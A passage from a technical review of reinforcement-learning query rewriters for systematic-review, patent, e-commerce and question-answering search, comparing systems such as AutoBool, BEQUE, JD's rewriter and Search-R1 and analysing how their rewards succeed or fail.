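| | AutoBool | 68.3 | 1.4 | 827 | 35.0% |
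| | Experts | 72.4 | 3.4 | 1,417 | 25.0% |

Training doubled Qwen3's recall. The improvement is also about twofold over the untrained model given the best prompt with example queries. Wang, Scells and colleagues report a sevenfold improvement over prompting with examples, but that comparison uses a prompt with which the untrained model mostly failed to write valid queries.

AutoBool has only a slim advantage over o3, a much larger OpenAI model. On recent reviews, its recall was less than two points higher and its precision was half of o3's. On the Seed Collection, o3 had higher recall and returned fewer papers. Since o3 dates from 2025 and current models are much stronger, AutoBool's more lasting advantage is that it has only 4 billion parameters, so an organisation can run it on its own machines.

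On CLEF TAR, AutoBool's average recall was within a point of the experts', but its queries exceeded 90% recall on only 51% of topics, compared with 79% for the experts' queries. A reviewer who needs 90% recall would therefore be much safer with an expert's query.

Wang, Scells and colleagues write in their abstract that AutoBool approaches experts' effectiveness while retrieving 10 to 16 times fewer documents, and later in the paper they say 17 times fewer on CLEF TAR. In their results, the reduction is 17.5 times on CLEF TAR and 1.7 times on the Seed Collection, both outside the range in the abstract.

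The counts have another problem. In the paper's worked example, on tuberculosis without symptoms in elderly people, a query written without reasoning returns more than 270,000 papers, so it should have failed the validity check. One query that size would also add 270 to an average over 1,000 topics, yet the published averages for generated queries are all below 1,000. Perhaps the software counted only the first thousand or so results, though the paper mentions no such limit. If so, the comparison with experts would greatly overstate the reduction in papers retrieved.

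AutoBool did best on topics with a distinctive name, such as the eye disease keratoconus. It did poorly with dental procedures and with broad words such as "validation" and "algorithm", which can make a query far too wide or far too narrow.

### Does it help to reason before writing the query?

DeepRetrieval and AutoBool give opposite results on whether written reasoning helps. DeepRetrieval's recall on PubMed fell from 65.07% to 51.90% without it. AutoBool reached 70.4% without reasoning, 54.5% when it reasoned freely, 52.6% with the conceptual method and 65.4% with the objective method.

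DeepRetrieval may have performed worse without reasoning partly because its training run was shorter. Its queries became so long that training and testing slowed down more than eightfold, and Jiang and colleagues stopped early. At step 400 the model was earning rewards for long, wordy queries. By step 600 it was repeating terms, and one query contained "ovarian atrophy" many times. The reward did not discourage this. AutoBool's reward has a precision term that penalises synonyms that bring in irrelevant papers, but it doesn't penalise repetition either.

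Jiang and colleagues believe that reasoning helps by making the model try a wider variety of queries early in training. Their model's reasoning grew shorter after about 50 steps, which fits this explanation, since the model would need to explore less once it had found a good style. AutoBool got variety in another way, by sampling queries at a temperature of 1.2 rather than DeepRetrieval's 0.6, which makes unusual words more likely. Recall rose with temperature in AutoBool's experiments, so reasoning may have helped it less.

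That would explain why reasoning was unnecessary, but not why it made results worse. One possible reason is that GRPO, the training algorithm, gives every token in an output equal credit. An output with free reasoning can run to about 2,000 tokens, compared with about 100 for a query alone, so most of each update goes to the reasoning. DeepRetrieval used PPO, whose critic can assign different values to the reasoning and the query.

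Results also depend on the model. When Wang, Scells and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in the same way, recall was 73.8% both with and without free reasoning, whereas Qwen3 8B reached 47.2% with reasoning and 71.2% without. However, Llama's training was unstable and sometimes collapsed when the model had to reason at length.

AutoBool's best result also depends heavily on the constants in the reward. With the original constants, the model without reasoning performed best at all three values of $\alpha$. The researchers then tested one lower and one higher value for each of the scaling factor, the constant $s$ and the two penalties. In all eight variants, recall without reasoning fell to between 39% and 55%, and the model that reasoned freely did better. Such large drops, whether a constant was raised or lowered, could be a sign of unstable training, but only repeated runs could show whether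 they are. AutoBool therefore provides little reason to drop reasoning in general.

### Narrowing a search in steps

Patent examiners have much the same problem as medical reviewers, because they must find any earlier document that discloses an invention and be able to justify how they searched. Specialists rarely manage with a single query. *Teaching Language Models to Narrow Boolean Patent Searches from Search Feedback* (Kawano, Marusaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained to write a sequence of queries, in which later queries can narrow earlier results or exclude them. The data come from 38,397 search reports of the Japan Patent Office.

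Kawano and colleagues reject precision as a target because a document that the report doesn't cite may still be relevant. They treat uncited documents as unlabelled. For each cited document, they measure the size of the smallest result set that contains it, which indicates how much someone would have to read to find it.

This is closer to AutoBool's reward than it sounds. For a given topic and recall, higher precision means fewer papers, so AutoBool's precision term also penalizes large result sets. The more important difference is that a broad patent search is not penalized if a later query narrows it down.

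The model first learned to imitate the experts' sequences. The researchers then ran its own sequences on the search engine and trained it on the results in two alternative ways. In one, it learned to prefer whole sequences with higher scores, where the score combined the size of the sets with penalties for invalid queries and excessive length. In the other, it learned mainly from individual queries that kept a cited document in the set while making the set smaller.

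| | Recall (%) | Median smallest set | Cited documents in sets under 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 96.6 | 282 | 28.2 |
| Imitation only | 79.8 | 768 | 14.0 |
| Preference for better sequences | 99.2 | 129.5 | 44.3 |
| Credit for narrowing queries | 87.5 | 48.5 | 55.1 |

The model trained on whole sequences beat the experts on all three measures. However, the experts also pursued relevant documents that they did not cite, and they get no credit for that in this comparison.

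The model trained on narrowing queries found cited documents in the smallest result sets, but it rarely used two techniques common among experts. Experts used patent classification codes in 38.5% of their queries, and the model in 2.4%. Experts subtracted an earlier result in 65.4% of queries to avoid reading the same documents twice, and the model in 4.4%. A query that subtracts an earlier result earns no credit for cited documents already found in that result. The model narrowed its searches almost entirely by adding words. Kawano and colleagues acknowledge that a series of nearly identical narrow queries could score well on their measure without saving the reader any work.

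### What the labels leave out

All these recall figures are relative to what earlier searchers found and cited. Suppose one query returns 700 papers, including 21 of the labelled studies. A second returns the same papers plus ten relevant studies that the reviewers overlooked. Its measured recall is the same, but its measured precision falls from 3.00% to 2.96%, so AutoBool's formula gives it slightly less reward. The reward therefore doesn't encourage the policy to find studies that reviewers missed. The same bias favours experts in any test whose labels come from experts' own searches.

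Labels can also include papers that a search on the topic shouldn't be expected to find. Achkar, Gollub and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews*, collected 301,871 reviews from 27 fields and point out that a review's reference list also contains background reading. They simplified the reviewers' own Boolean queries and ran 12,005 of them in OpenAlex, an open index of research. On average, the queries recovered only 24.5% of the references. Background papers, the simplification and the change of database probably each account for part of the shortfall. AutoBool's restriction to the results section should remove much of the background reading, though authors also cite papers there to compare them with their own findings.

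A harder problem is that the labels depend on reviewers' rules about which studies to include, such as the patients' ages or the type of study, but AutoBool receives only the review's title. In the tuberculosis example, the title doesn't specify who counts as elderly or how a study must have diagnosed the disease. Two teams could decide these points differently and cite different studies under the same title.

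A policy that is not given a review's inclusion and exclusion criteria can only guess the usual ones, as DeepRetrieval may have done with randomised trials. That guess will often be right, but limiting a search to randomised trials would exclude most of the evidence for a reviewer who wanted observational studies. Putting the criteria in the prompt would remove some of the guesswork. Achkar and colleagues provide data for this, with an objective, a search strategy and inclusion or exclusion criteria extracted from 38,292 of the reviews in their dataset.

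## Clicks and purchases as the reward in online shops

Several large online shops have used records of what shoppers clicked and bought to train or test query rewriters. A systematic review lists the studies its authors judged relevant, but a shop has no such list for its searches, because its stock keeps changing and nobody could label millions of queries and products by hand.

Shops need rewriters because shoppers and sellers use different words. *Large Language Model based Long-tail Query Rewriting in Taobao Search* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a shopper on Taobao, a large Chinese marketplace, who types "self-building blind box". Sellers call the product a "DIY blind box", so a keyword search may miss it. On Amazon's Indian site, shoppers mix languages, as in "women payal" for women's anklets. On eBay, one seller lists a shirt as 2XL and another as XXL. A search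 with rare wording can therefore return almost no results even when the shop stocks the product.

### How Taobao trained its rewriter

Taobao has used BEQUE, a query rewriter developed by Peng and colleagues, since October 2023. The previous rewriter could only choose among queries already in the search system, which worked for popular searches but often left rare ones without a good match. BEQUE writes new queries with a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, which the researchers trained in three stages.

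For the first stage, imitation, the researchers took about 20 million of the old rewriter's outputs from Taobao's logs. They kept about 2%, or 419,806 query-rewrite pairs, in which the rewrite retrieved products relevant to the original query and added enough products to that query's results. They also included 155,662 human-written rewrites and 150,000 examples of related tasks, such as predicting a product's title from a query.

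In the second stage, the trained model wrote five rewrites for each of 10,000 queries. An offline copy of Taobao's search engine ran them all, and a program scored the results in three ways:

- relevance, the share of the rewrite's products that Taobao's relevance model judges suitable for the original query
- increment, the growth in the number of relevant, high-quality products when the rewrite's results join those of the original query
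- hit rate, which compares the results with what people bought

The hit rate of a rewrite $y$ for a query $x$ is

$$\text{hitrate}(x,y)=\frac{|E\cap(Z_x\cup Z_y)|}{|\{e\in E: f(x,e)>\tau\}|}$$

where $E$ is a set of products that people bought without using search, $Z_x$ and $Z_y$ are the products that the query and the rewrite retrieve, and $f$ is the relevance model's score. The idea is that if someone buys a relevant product by another route, the search probably failed to find it. Only the denominator tests for relevance, however. As written, the formula also gives a rewrite credit for retrieving an unrelated product that somebody happened to buy.

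The third stage trained the model to make better rewrites more probable than worse ones. With a query's rewrites ordered from best to worst, training minimises

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\log\frac{\exp(s_k/T_k^k)}{\sum_{i=k}^{n}\exp(s_i/T_k^i)}$$

where $s_i$ is the model's normalised log probability of rewrite $i$. The first term compares the best rewrite with all the others, the next compares the second best with those below it, and so on. For $i>k$, $T_k^i$ is one divided by the difference between the two rewrites' scores, so a large difference has more influence than a small one. $T_k^k$ is the smallest of these values. An added imitation term keeps the output normal. This is preference learning from stored results, as in LeReT, rather than reinforcement learning in the strict sense.

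The researchers trained separate versions on each of the three scores. The table gives the results on 14,981 test queries, half of them rare.

| Rewriter | Relevance (%) | Increment (%) | Hit rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous rewriter | 69.6 | 90.0 | 12.95 |
| Imitation of unfiltered logs | 61.4 | 109.6 | 14.58 |
| Imitation of filtered logs and related tasks | 62.6 | 133.2 | 15.63 |
| BEQUE ranked by relevance | 62.3 | 164.0 | 16.43 |
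| BEQUE ranked by increment | 57.7 | 198.7 | 17.27 |
| BEQUE ranked by hit rate | 62.1 | 167.0 | 16.64 |

The version trained to find more products achieved the highest hit rate, ahead of the version trained on purchases. Peng and colleagues suggest that the hit rate may be too complex for the model to learn which rewrites are better. Retrieving more products lowered relevance by about 5 points compared with imitating the filtered logs. On the rarest queries, only 2.4% of the products this version retrieved were relevant, compared with 10.0% for the previous rewriter. Taobao ranks a rewrite's results together with those of the original query, so shoppers would not see most of the irrelevant products.

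Peng and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a learned reward model, and it did worse. When they rewarded increment, relevance fell to 42.5%, and increment itself was only 75.9%. They blame the reward model for capturing the search engine's behaviour poorly, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning with the engine's own scores.

BEQUE is too slow to run during a search, so Taobao prepares rewrites in advance for queries whose results are less than 70% relevant. These queries account for about 27% of page views. When a shopper types one of them, Taobao looks up the stored rewrite. A 14-day A/B test compared randomly chosen shoppers who got BEQUE with shoppers who got the previous rewriter. BEQUE changed sales as follows.

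| Searches | Sales value | Transactions | Visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.40% | +0.34% | +0.33% |
| Those with a BEQUE rewrite | +2.96% | +1.36% | +1.22% |
| Rare queries with a rewrite | +1.57% | +2.52% | +2.32% |
| Queries with few results and a rewrite | +18.66% | +5.90% | +6.25% |

Peng and colleagues disregard the sales values for the last two groups, including the striking 18.66%, because those groups are so small. The transaction figures are more consistent with each other. A rise of 1.36% on 27% of searches would give 0.37% overall, close to the 0.34% they measured. The paper gives no margins of error. The test also compared BEQUE with a rewriter of a completely different design, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the ranking stage.

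### Clicks inside the reward at JD

JD, another large Chinese shop, uses clicks directly in a reinforcement learning reward. In *Relevance Matters*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an 8-billion-parameter rewriter trained with GRPO, which JD has used since August 2025. The main part of its reward is

$$r_{\text{feedback}}=r_{\text{relevance}}\times r_{\text{breadth}}+r_{\text{clicks}}$$

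The first factor is the product of the relevance scores of the items the rewrite retrieves. The second is the number of items that the original query missed, divided by the number it found. The click term uses logs of the items shoppers clicked after typing the original query. A rewrite earns 3 points for each of these items in the top 30% of its results, 2 points for each of the others in the top 70%, and 1 point for each one ranked lower. The researchers also multiply the total by a factor that is higher for short rewrites worded differently from the query.

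They trained separate models on each part of the reward. Recall here refers to products that shoppers had often clicked.

| Reward | Recall (%) | Relevance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 63.74 | 72.32 |
| Clicks alone | 64.04 | 74.17 |
| Breadth alone | 47.22 | 33.97 |
| Relevance alone | 34.07 | 84.15 |
| Full reward without the relevance tag | 70.18 | 64.16 |
| Full reward | 67.94 | 69.65 |

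Rewarding only breadth taught the model to retrieve products that had little to do with the query. Rewarding only relevance made its rewrites so conservative that they missed most of the clicked products. Rewarding only clicks caused neither problem but taught the model very little, possibly because the imitation stage had already selected rewrites that retrieved clicked products. Compared with imitation, the full reward raised recall by 4.2 points but lowered relevance by 2.7 points, even though Dai and colleagues present their training as a way to improve relevance.

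The relevance tag guards against drift, where a rewrite moves away from what the shopper asked for. After each rewrite, the model must predict whether the retrieved products will pass a relevance threshold (1) or not (0), and a wrong prediction reduces the reward to zero. When the model rewrote "Xiaomi pad" as "tablet", dropping the brand, it tagged the rewrite 0. JD discards rewrites tagged 0 before they reach the search engine. In training, however, a correct 0 gets the same credit as a correct 1, so the tag teaches the model to recognise bad rewrites but doesn't directly discourage it from writing them.

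In a seven-day test on 10% of JD's traffic, the share of users who bought something was 0.181% higher than with the previous rewriter, and click-through was 0.082% higher. The paper does not report how much these rates usually vary from week to week, which matters for such small changes.

### Rewards from product counts and relevance models

Other shops have kept shoppers' behaviour out of the reward. At Amazon, Agrawal, Merugu and Sembium (2023), in *Enhancing E-commerce Product Search through Reinforcement Learning-Powered Query Reformulation*, trained a small T5 model to find as many relevant products as possible. Their reward for a rewrite $\hat Q$ of a query $Q$ is

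$$r(\hat Q)=\begin{cases}\text{rel}(Q,\hat Q)\times\text{cov}(\hat Q) & \text{if } 0.5\le \text{rel}(Q,\hat Q)\le 0.95\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The relevance score, rel, comes from a model trained on about two million human-checked query pairs. The coverage, cov, is the number of different products that Amazon's logs show for past searches of the rewrite. The lower limit on relevance guards against drift, and the upper limit stops the rewriting model from repeatedly earning the reward with near copies of the query.

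The system wrote ten rewrites of each query. Together they found 3,626 relevant products on average, compared with 2,820 for an imitation-trained model, a gain of 28.6%. Much of the gain came from a sampling method that makes the rewrites differ, which raised the imitation-trained model's count to 3,327. Reinforcement learning added about 9% to that. Agrawal and colleagues did not test the system on live shoppers, but they suggest that purchases or revenue could replace the product count in the reward.

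eBay's rewriter learned from a similar reward, but eBay did test it on shoppers. Zhang, Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *LESER*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on relevance plus a small bonus for the number of results. A separate model, trained on human judgements, scored the relevance. For 73% of test queries the rewrites found additional products, compared with 17% for GPT-4.1 with examples in its prompt. Relevance improved for 32% of queries, against 28% for GPT-4.1. In a two-week test, click-through and total sales rose and fewer shoppers abandoned their searches, but eBay keeps the exact figures confidential. These gains show that a shop can increase clicks without rewarding them.

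*Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) also uses a model's judgement in place of clicks. Shopify's system generates product codes instead of queries, and a 2-billion-parameter judge scores products against the buyer's query and profile. Products the judge has not scored receive the average reward of their group, so training neither encourages nor discourages them.

### Simulated shoppers and live feedback

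Etsy has experimented with artificial shoppers. In *OptAgent*, Handa, Blincoe and colleagues (2025) have five copies of a language model run a rewrite on the site and read the products' descriptions, prices and reviews. They rate each product's relevance from −1 to 1 and decide what to buy. The rewrite's score is

$$F=0.5\,s_{10}+0.4\,s_{\text{all}}+0.1\left(1-e^{-0.02\,p}\right)$$

where $s_{10}$ and $s_{\text{all}}$ are the average relevance of the top ten products and of the whole first page, and $p$ is the amount spent. The system doesn't train a model. It improves each query separately by repeatedly combining and altering the best rewrites.

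Spending has a small weight, but it can decide between similar rewrites. Raising the simulated basket value from 20 to 100 adds 0.053 to the score, enough to offset a fall of about 0.06 in both relevance averages. A rewrite can therefore score higher by leading the simulated shoppers to more expensive products that fit the query slightly less well.

The method raised the score by 22% over the shoppers' own queries, and by 3.4% over generating several rewrites and choosing the best. Both comparisons use the score that the method maximises, so they do not show that real shoppers would be happier. The agents' relevance ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.55, about the same as two people's ratings did with each other (0.53), but this check did not cover the agents' purchases. Handa and colleagues first gave the agents personalities, but found that even a harmless trait could lead to discriminatory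 choices, so they varied the randomness of the model's output instead.

Taobao has gone furthest in using live shopper behaviour, though for a different task. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that suggests searches on the shop's home page before the shopper types anything and is updated daily with reinforcement learning. In a 30-day test, orders credited to the suggestions rose by 10.31% and sales value by 10.68%. These gains are far larger than those from rewriting, but a suggestion, unlike a rewrite, can't distort a typed query and takes effect only if the shopper clicks on it.

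### What clicks and purchases fail to record

Shoppers look at the top of a page more than the bottom, so a product's position affects how many clicks it gets. Suppose 90% of shoppers look at the first product and 10% at the twentieth, and half of those who see either product click on it. The first gets 45 clicks per hundred searches and the twentieth 5. A common correction divides each count by the chance that a shopper saw the product, which gives 50 for both. This correction depends on good estimates of those chances, and it cannot help with a product the shop never displayed, because both the clicks and the chance of seeing it are zero.

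A rewrite is meant to find products that the original query missed, but shoppers can't click on products they were never shown. JD's click term therefore gives these products no credit, however suitable they are. Taobao's hit rate partly solves this by using purchases made outside search, but shoppers still have to find a product before they can buy it.

Logs also contain the most information about frequent searches, which need the least help. *Online Bayesian Learning for E-Commerce Query Reformulation* (Hiranandani, Katariya and colleagues) notes that past clicks and purchases usually serve frequent queries well, but relying on them too heavily can harm results for rare ones. New products have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Adversarial Query Generation to Enhance Relevance* (Jagatap, Anand and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on past behaviour become less effective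 when there is no history to learn from. A reward based on clicks can make this worse, because a rewrite that leads to well-known products earns a higher reward and gives those products still more clicks.

Purchases also take time. Someone may compare sofas for weeks before buying one, perhaps after several searches or in a physical shop, and the shop must decide which search to credit. A return may come weeks after that. If a policy is updated daily, each update will use the clicks from recent searches but few of the later purchases and hardly any of the returns.

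### When a worse rewrite earns more

In an invented example, shoppers search for "nickel-free hoop earrings", many of them because nickel gives them a rash. The shop tries two rewrites, "hoop earrings without nickel" and "hoop earrings", each on a thousand of these shoppers. Many of the listings don't state what metal the earrings contain, and some shoppers assume that everything the search returns is nickel-free.

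| Per 1,000 shoppers (invented figures) | "hoop earrings without nickel" | "hoop earrings" |
|---|---|---|
| Products found | 8 | 200 |
| Clicks | 180 | 320 |
| Purchases | 60 | 75 |
| Purchases of nickel-free earrings | 60 | 30 |
| Purchases kept after returns | 57 | 50 |

The second rewrite gets more clicks and purchases, although half as many people get what they asked for. In a GRPO group of only these two rewrites, it would have an advantage of +1 and the faithful one −1, whether the reward is clicks or purchases. The faithful rewrite earns the higher reward only if the shop waits for the returns and subtracts them from purchases.

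A relevance filter might not catch the problem, because every product is still a pair of hoop earrings. Suppose a relevance model scores the faithful rewrite 0.9 and the other 0.8. Both scores are within Amazon's limits, and Amazon's formula would give the faithful rewrite a reward of 7.2 and the other 160. Raising the lower limit to 0.85 would exclude the bad rewrite, but also many good ones whose wording differs from the shopper's.

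Something similar appears in Agrawal and colleagues' own examples of successful rewrites. The sample query is for a green saree in chanderi silk, a fabric from central India. All three of the reinforcement-trained model's rewrites keep "chanderi" and "silk" but omit "green". The model did improve on one form of drift. For a one-kilogram bag of a particular brand of flour, the imitation-trained model had sometimes suggested ghee or a 25-kilogram bag, while the reinforcement-trained model's examples keep both the brand and the weight.

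Other safeguards limit the harm from a bad rewrite. *TaskBridge* (2026), an entry in a shopping-search competition, keeps the shopper's exact words as one of its five candidates and has a "conservative" role check the others for drift. Taobao and eBay add the rewrite's results to those of the original query instead of replacing them. This helps only partly, because the products still compete for places on the page. Similarly, Dai and colleagues warn that too many varied rewrites can use up retrieval capacity that other search methods need.

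eBay's rewriter can also leave a query alone, as it did with one for a specific model of Bose headphones. It was freer with "ergonomic mouse", for which one of its rewrites named a Logitech trackball that the shopper had not asked for.

A shop can also check relevance first and use engagement only to order the products it has judged relevant. *Unified Supervision for Walmart's Sponsored Search Retrieval* (2026) trains a retriever this way. Relevance labels alone raised precision in the top 25 results from 0.794 to 0.873, and adding engagement raised it to 0.877. The same method would suit a rewriter, but in the earrings example it would work only if the relevance check treated "nickel-free" as a requirement and not just as one of three words.

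### Is a purchase evidence of intent?

Shops can reply that a purchase is better evidence of what someone wanted than the words they typed, since people often type the first description that comes to mind. A shopper who searches for a green saree but sees and buys a blue one has learned something about their own taste, and a rewriter that restricted the search to green would have served them worse. A purchase also costs money, so it is a stronger signal than a click. *AIGQ* uses this reasoning when it treats the rise in orders as a sign that its queries capture what users want.

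Some evidence suggests that relevance and purchases rise together. *Knowledge Distillation for Enhancing Walmart E-commerce Search Relevance Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a ranking model built to judge relevance. In a two-week test on rare queries, shoppers added products to their baskets 0.8% more often per session than with the previous model, and needed 1.1% fewer clicks before adding one. Because better results can reduce the clicks needed for each purchase, clicks are a weaker reward than purchases.

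Cases like the earrings example can still occur when purchases rise on average. A randomised test can show that a new rewriter causes more sales, but not that each buyer received what they had specified. Purchases are the strongest evidence of a match for preferences the shopper can judge from the page, such as colour or style. They are much weaker evidence for allergens, compatibility with a particular device or anything else the buyer discovers only after delivery. When the reward is revenue, the shop's interests also differ from the shopper's, because a more expensive purchase counts for more even if a cheaper product would have done as well.

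Data on product returns and repeat searches for the same item would help to separate these cases, as would asking buyers whether the product met their stated requirements. *AIGQ* comes closest to such a check, reporting a 3.73% increase in the number of shoppers who came back within seven days. The increase is a sign that the suggested queries did not put people off, though shoppers may come back for many reasons. BEQUE's and JD's live tests measured purchases, visits or clicks but not product returns, so they cannot show whether a rewrite found the right product or sold a tempting substitute.

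## Training one model to search and answer

In most of the systems above, the trained model only finds information, and a reader model, a reviewer or a shopper uses it. In March 2025, three groups each trained one model to do both: Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) in *R1-Searcher*; Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) in *ReSearch*; and Jin and colleagues, who built Search-R1. In each system, the model also decides whether to search and when to stop. Apart from small bonuses in two of them, the reward depends only on the answer.

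The groups took the idea from DeepSeek-R1, a model that had learned to reason at length from rewards for correct final answers. Jin and colleagues describe Search-R1 as an extension of that method to a model with a search engine. This training needs only questions and answers, but the model must learn on its own which queries helped.

### Inside a Search-R1 rollout

Search-R1 starts from a short prompt that instructs the model to reason between one pair of tags whenever it receives new information, put any query between a second pair, and put its answer between a third. It also allows the model to search any number of times, or to answer directly if it needs no outside knowledge. The prompt gives no advice on how to search, because Jin and colleagues wanted to observe what the model would learn on its own.

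A program then runs the following loop:

1. The model writes until it closes a query or an answer.
2. After a query, the program sends it to the retriever and pastes the top three passages into the text, between a fourth pair of tags.
3. The model continues writing with everything so far in view.
4. If the model stops without a query or an answer, the program inserts a sentence telling it to rethink.
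5. The rollout ends when the model answers or has used up four actions.

In the published algorithm, answering uses one of the agent's four actions, so the agent can search at most three times and still answer. The only reward is exact match.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent must find the city and state where the singer behind a women's perfume called Curious was born. It has to identify the singer before it can look up the birthplace. The table shows what the trained 7-billion-parameter model did and which parts of such a rollout are used to update the model during training.

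| Part of the rollout | Source | Updated? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and question | Prompt | No |
| Reasoning, then the query "Curious fragrance information" | Model | Yes |
| Passage naming Britney Spears | Retriever | No |
| Reasoning, then the query "Britney Spears birthplace" | Model | Yes |
| Passage giving McComb, Mississippi | Retriever | No |
| Reasoning, then the query "McComb, Mississippi location" | Model | Yes |
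| Passage about the city of McComb | Retriever | No |
| Reasoning, then the answer "McComb, Mississippi" | Model | Yes |

A model that Jin and colleagues had trained without a search engine assumed the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

Search-R1 leaves the retrieved passages out of the update, a technique called masking. Ordinary PPO would treat every token in the rollout as the model's own action. After a correct answer, it would make the model more likely to write those Wikipedia sentences itself, and after a wrong answer less likely, and neither change would teach it to search. Search-R1 therefore maximises

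$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_t I_t\,\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right)$$

where $I_t$ is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for a retrieved one. The passages still influence training indirectly, because the model's later words depend on them.

Masking retrieved text had a large effect. Without it, average exact match fell from 43.1% to 34.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 30.3% to 26.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model. An untrained 3-billion-parameter model reached 27.0% with a single plain search. R1-Searcher and ReSearch also mask retrieved text.

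The third search in the example was unnecessary because the second passage had already given the city and state. Jin and colleagues interpret this search as the model verifying its answer. But the model's stated reason was that it still had to find out which city and state McComb, Mississippi was, which looks more like confusion.

The reward does little to discourage such a search. Each token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point, given the paper's settings and ignoring the small penalty for drift. Suppose the critic predicts 0.4 at the start and 0.9 after the second passage arrives. The correct answer then gives the first query an advantage of 0.6 and the third an advantage of 0.1, so training still slightly encourages the needless search. GRPO would give all three queries the same advantage.

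### What Search-R1 gained

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using a dense retriever to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They tested the models on those two datasets and five others. Most questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA can be answered with one search, while HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle require several facts. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also learned to follow requests.

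| Average exact match over seven datasets (%) | 7B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no search | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without search (base model) | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| Untrained, plain retrieval | 30.4 | 27.0 |
| Search-R1, from the base model | 43.1 | 30.3 |
| Search-R1, from the instruction-tuned model | 38.5 | 32.5 |

The paper reports relative gains of 41% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for the 3-billion one. These match the better Search-R1 model's lead over plain retrieval at each size, 12.7 and 5.5 percentage points respectively. With 14 billion parameters, the lead grew to almost 20 points. The 7-billion-parameter model gained much more on Bamboogle, where exact match rose from 20.8% to 43.2%, than on TriviaQA, where it rose from 58.5% to 63.8%.

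Some of this gain probably has nothing to do with searching. The plain-retrieval model was untrained, so it had not learned to give the brief answers that exact match requires. Reinforcement learning without a search engine raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 9.5 points. When the s3 researchers gave Search-R1's documents to frozen readers and scored the answers more leniently, accuracy was only about 6 points higher than with plain retrieval. That test used a slightly different set of questions, but it suggests that better documents account for perhaps half of the published gain.

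The 7-billion-parameter model reached 37.5% with one passage per search, 43.1% with three and 40.0% with five. With five, the reward rose fastest at first but later declined and became unstable. Jin and colleagues suggest that one passage too often misses the answer, while five include enough irrelevant text that the model learns not to rely on its search results.

### Bonuses for searching

Jin and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, but a model that seldom searches gets few chances to learn that searching helps. Song and colleagues addressed this in R1-Searcher by training in two stages. In the first, on 350 questions, a rollout earned 0.5 for making at least one search, even a useless one, and 0.5 for correct formatting, whether or not the answer was right. The second stage used 8,148 questions that an untrained model had needed at least ten attempts to get right. It removed the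 search reward and instead rewarded the token-F1 of the answer, with a penalty of 2 for bad formatting.

Song and colleagues report gains of 48% on HotpotQA and 22% on 2WikiMultiHopQA over ReARTeR, a method that explores many search paths before answering. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model accepted.

| Accuracy (%) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
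| ReARTeR with GPT-4o-mini | 50.6 | 53.4 | 54.4 | 30.2 |
| R1-Searcher with Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 65.0 | 54.4 | 31.4 |

R1-Searcher's training questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. On the other two datasets, it tied with ReARTeR or beat it by about a point. It is still an achievement for a model with only 7 billion parameters to match a commercial one, but the large gains occurred only on the kinds of question it was trained on.

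ReSearch provides better evidence that the skill transfers. Chen and colleagues trained it with GRPO on MuSiQue alone. The reward was the answer's token-F1 score, or 0.1 if the answer was well formatted but shared no words with the gold answer. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model reached 47.6% exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 43.5% on HotpotQA, while the best untrained methods reached 27.9% and 34.4%. All these datasets draw on Wikipedia, so the results do not show how the model would search a different collection.

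The three papers used different training questions, retrievers and scoring, which makes their results hard to compare. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the released agents on the same 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks. Search-R1 answered 50.9% correctly and R1-Searcher 40.8%, so the early bonus for searching did not give R1-Searcher a lasting advantage.

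### Several queries at each step

A Search-R1 agent writes one query at a time, so a badly worded query wastes one of its few actions. Zhao, Yu and Xu (2025), in *Beyond the limitation of a single query*, trained an agent called ExpandSearch to write several versions of a query at each step, and the retriever runs them in parallel. For example, it might also search for "his death place" when the question is about where somebody died, or "Alex's family" when it is about Alex's father. A frozen language model, called the squeezer, then condenses all the retrieved passages into a short summary for the agent. The reward is exact match plus 0.2 for correct formatting.

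ExpandSearch with a 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 45.7% on Search-R1's seven datasets, compared with 43.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1. But the squeezer in that experiment was a much larger model than the agent. With an 8-billion-parameter squeezer, ExpandSearch averaged 38.9%.

A second experiment separates the contributions. Each system received up to 15 passages per step.

| System | Exact match (%) |
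|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 33.2 |
| Search-R1, prompted to write several queries, with squeezer | 33.0 |
| ExpandSearch without squeezer | 36.4 |
| ExpandSearch | 44.6 |

Training the agent to write several queries added 3.2 points, and the squeezer, which summarizes the search results, added another 8.2. The squeezer and the new prompt did not help an agent that had not trained with them, so the agent evidently had to learn to use the summaries. Even so, most of the improvement came from having a larger model read the results.

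About 63% of ExpandSearch's query versions only changed the wording, and the rest broadened the topic. ExpandSearch used a dense retriever, which should handle synonyms, yet removing the reworded versions lowered exact match by about 4 points. Removing the broader versions lowered it slightly more.

### Learning when memory is enough

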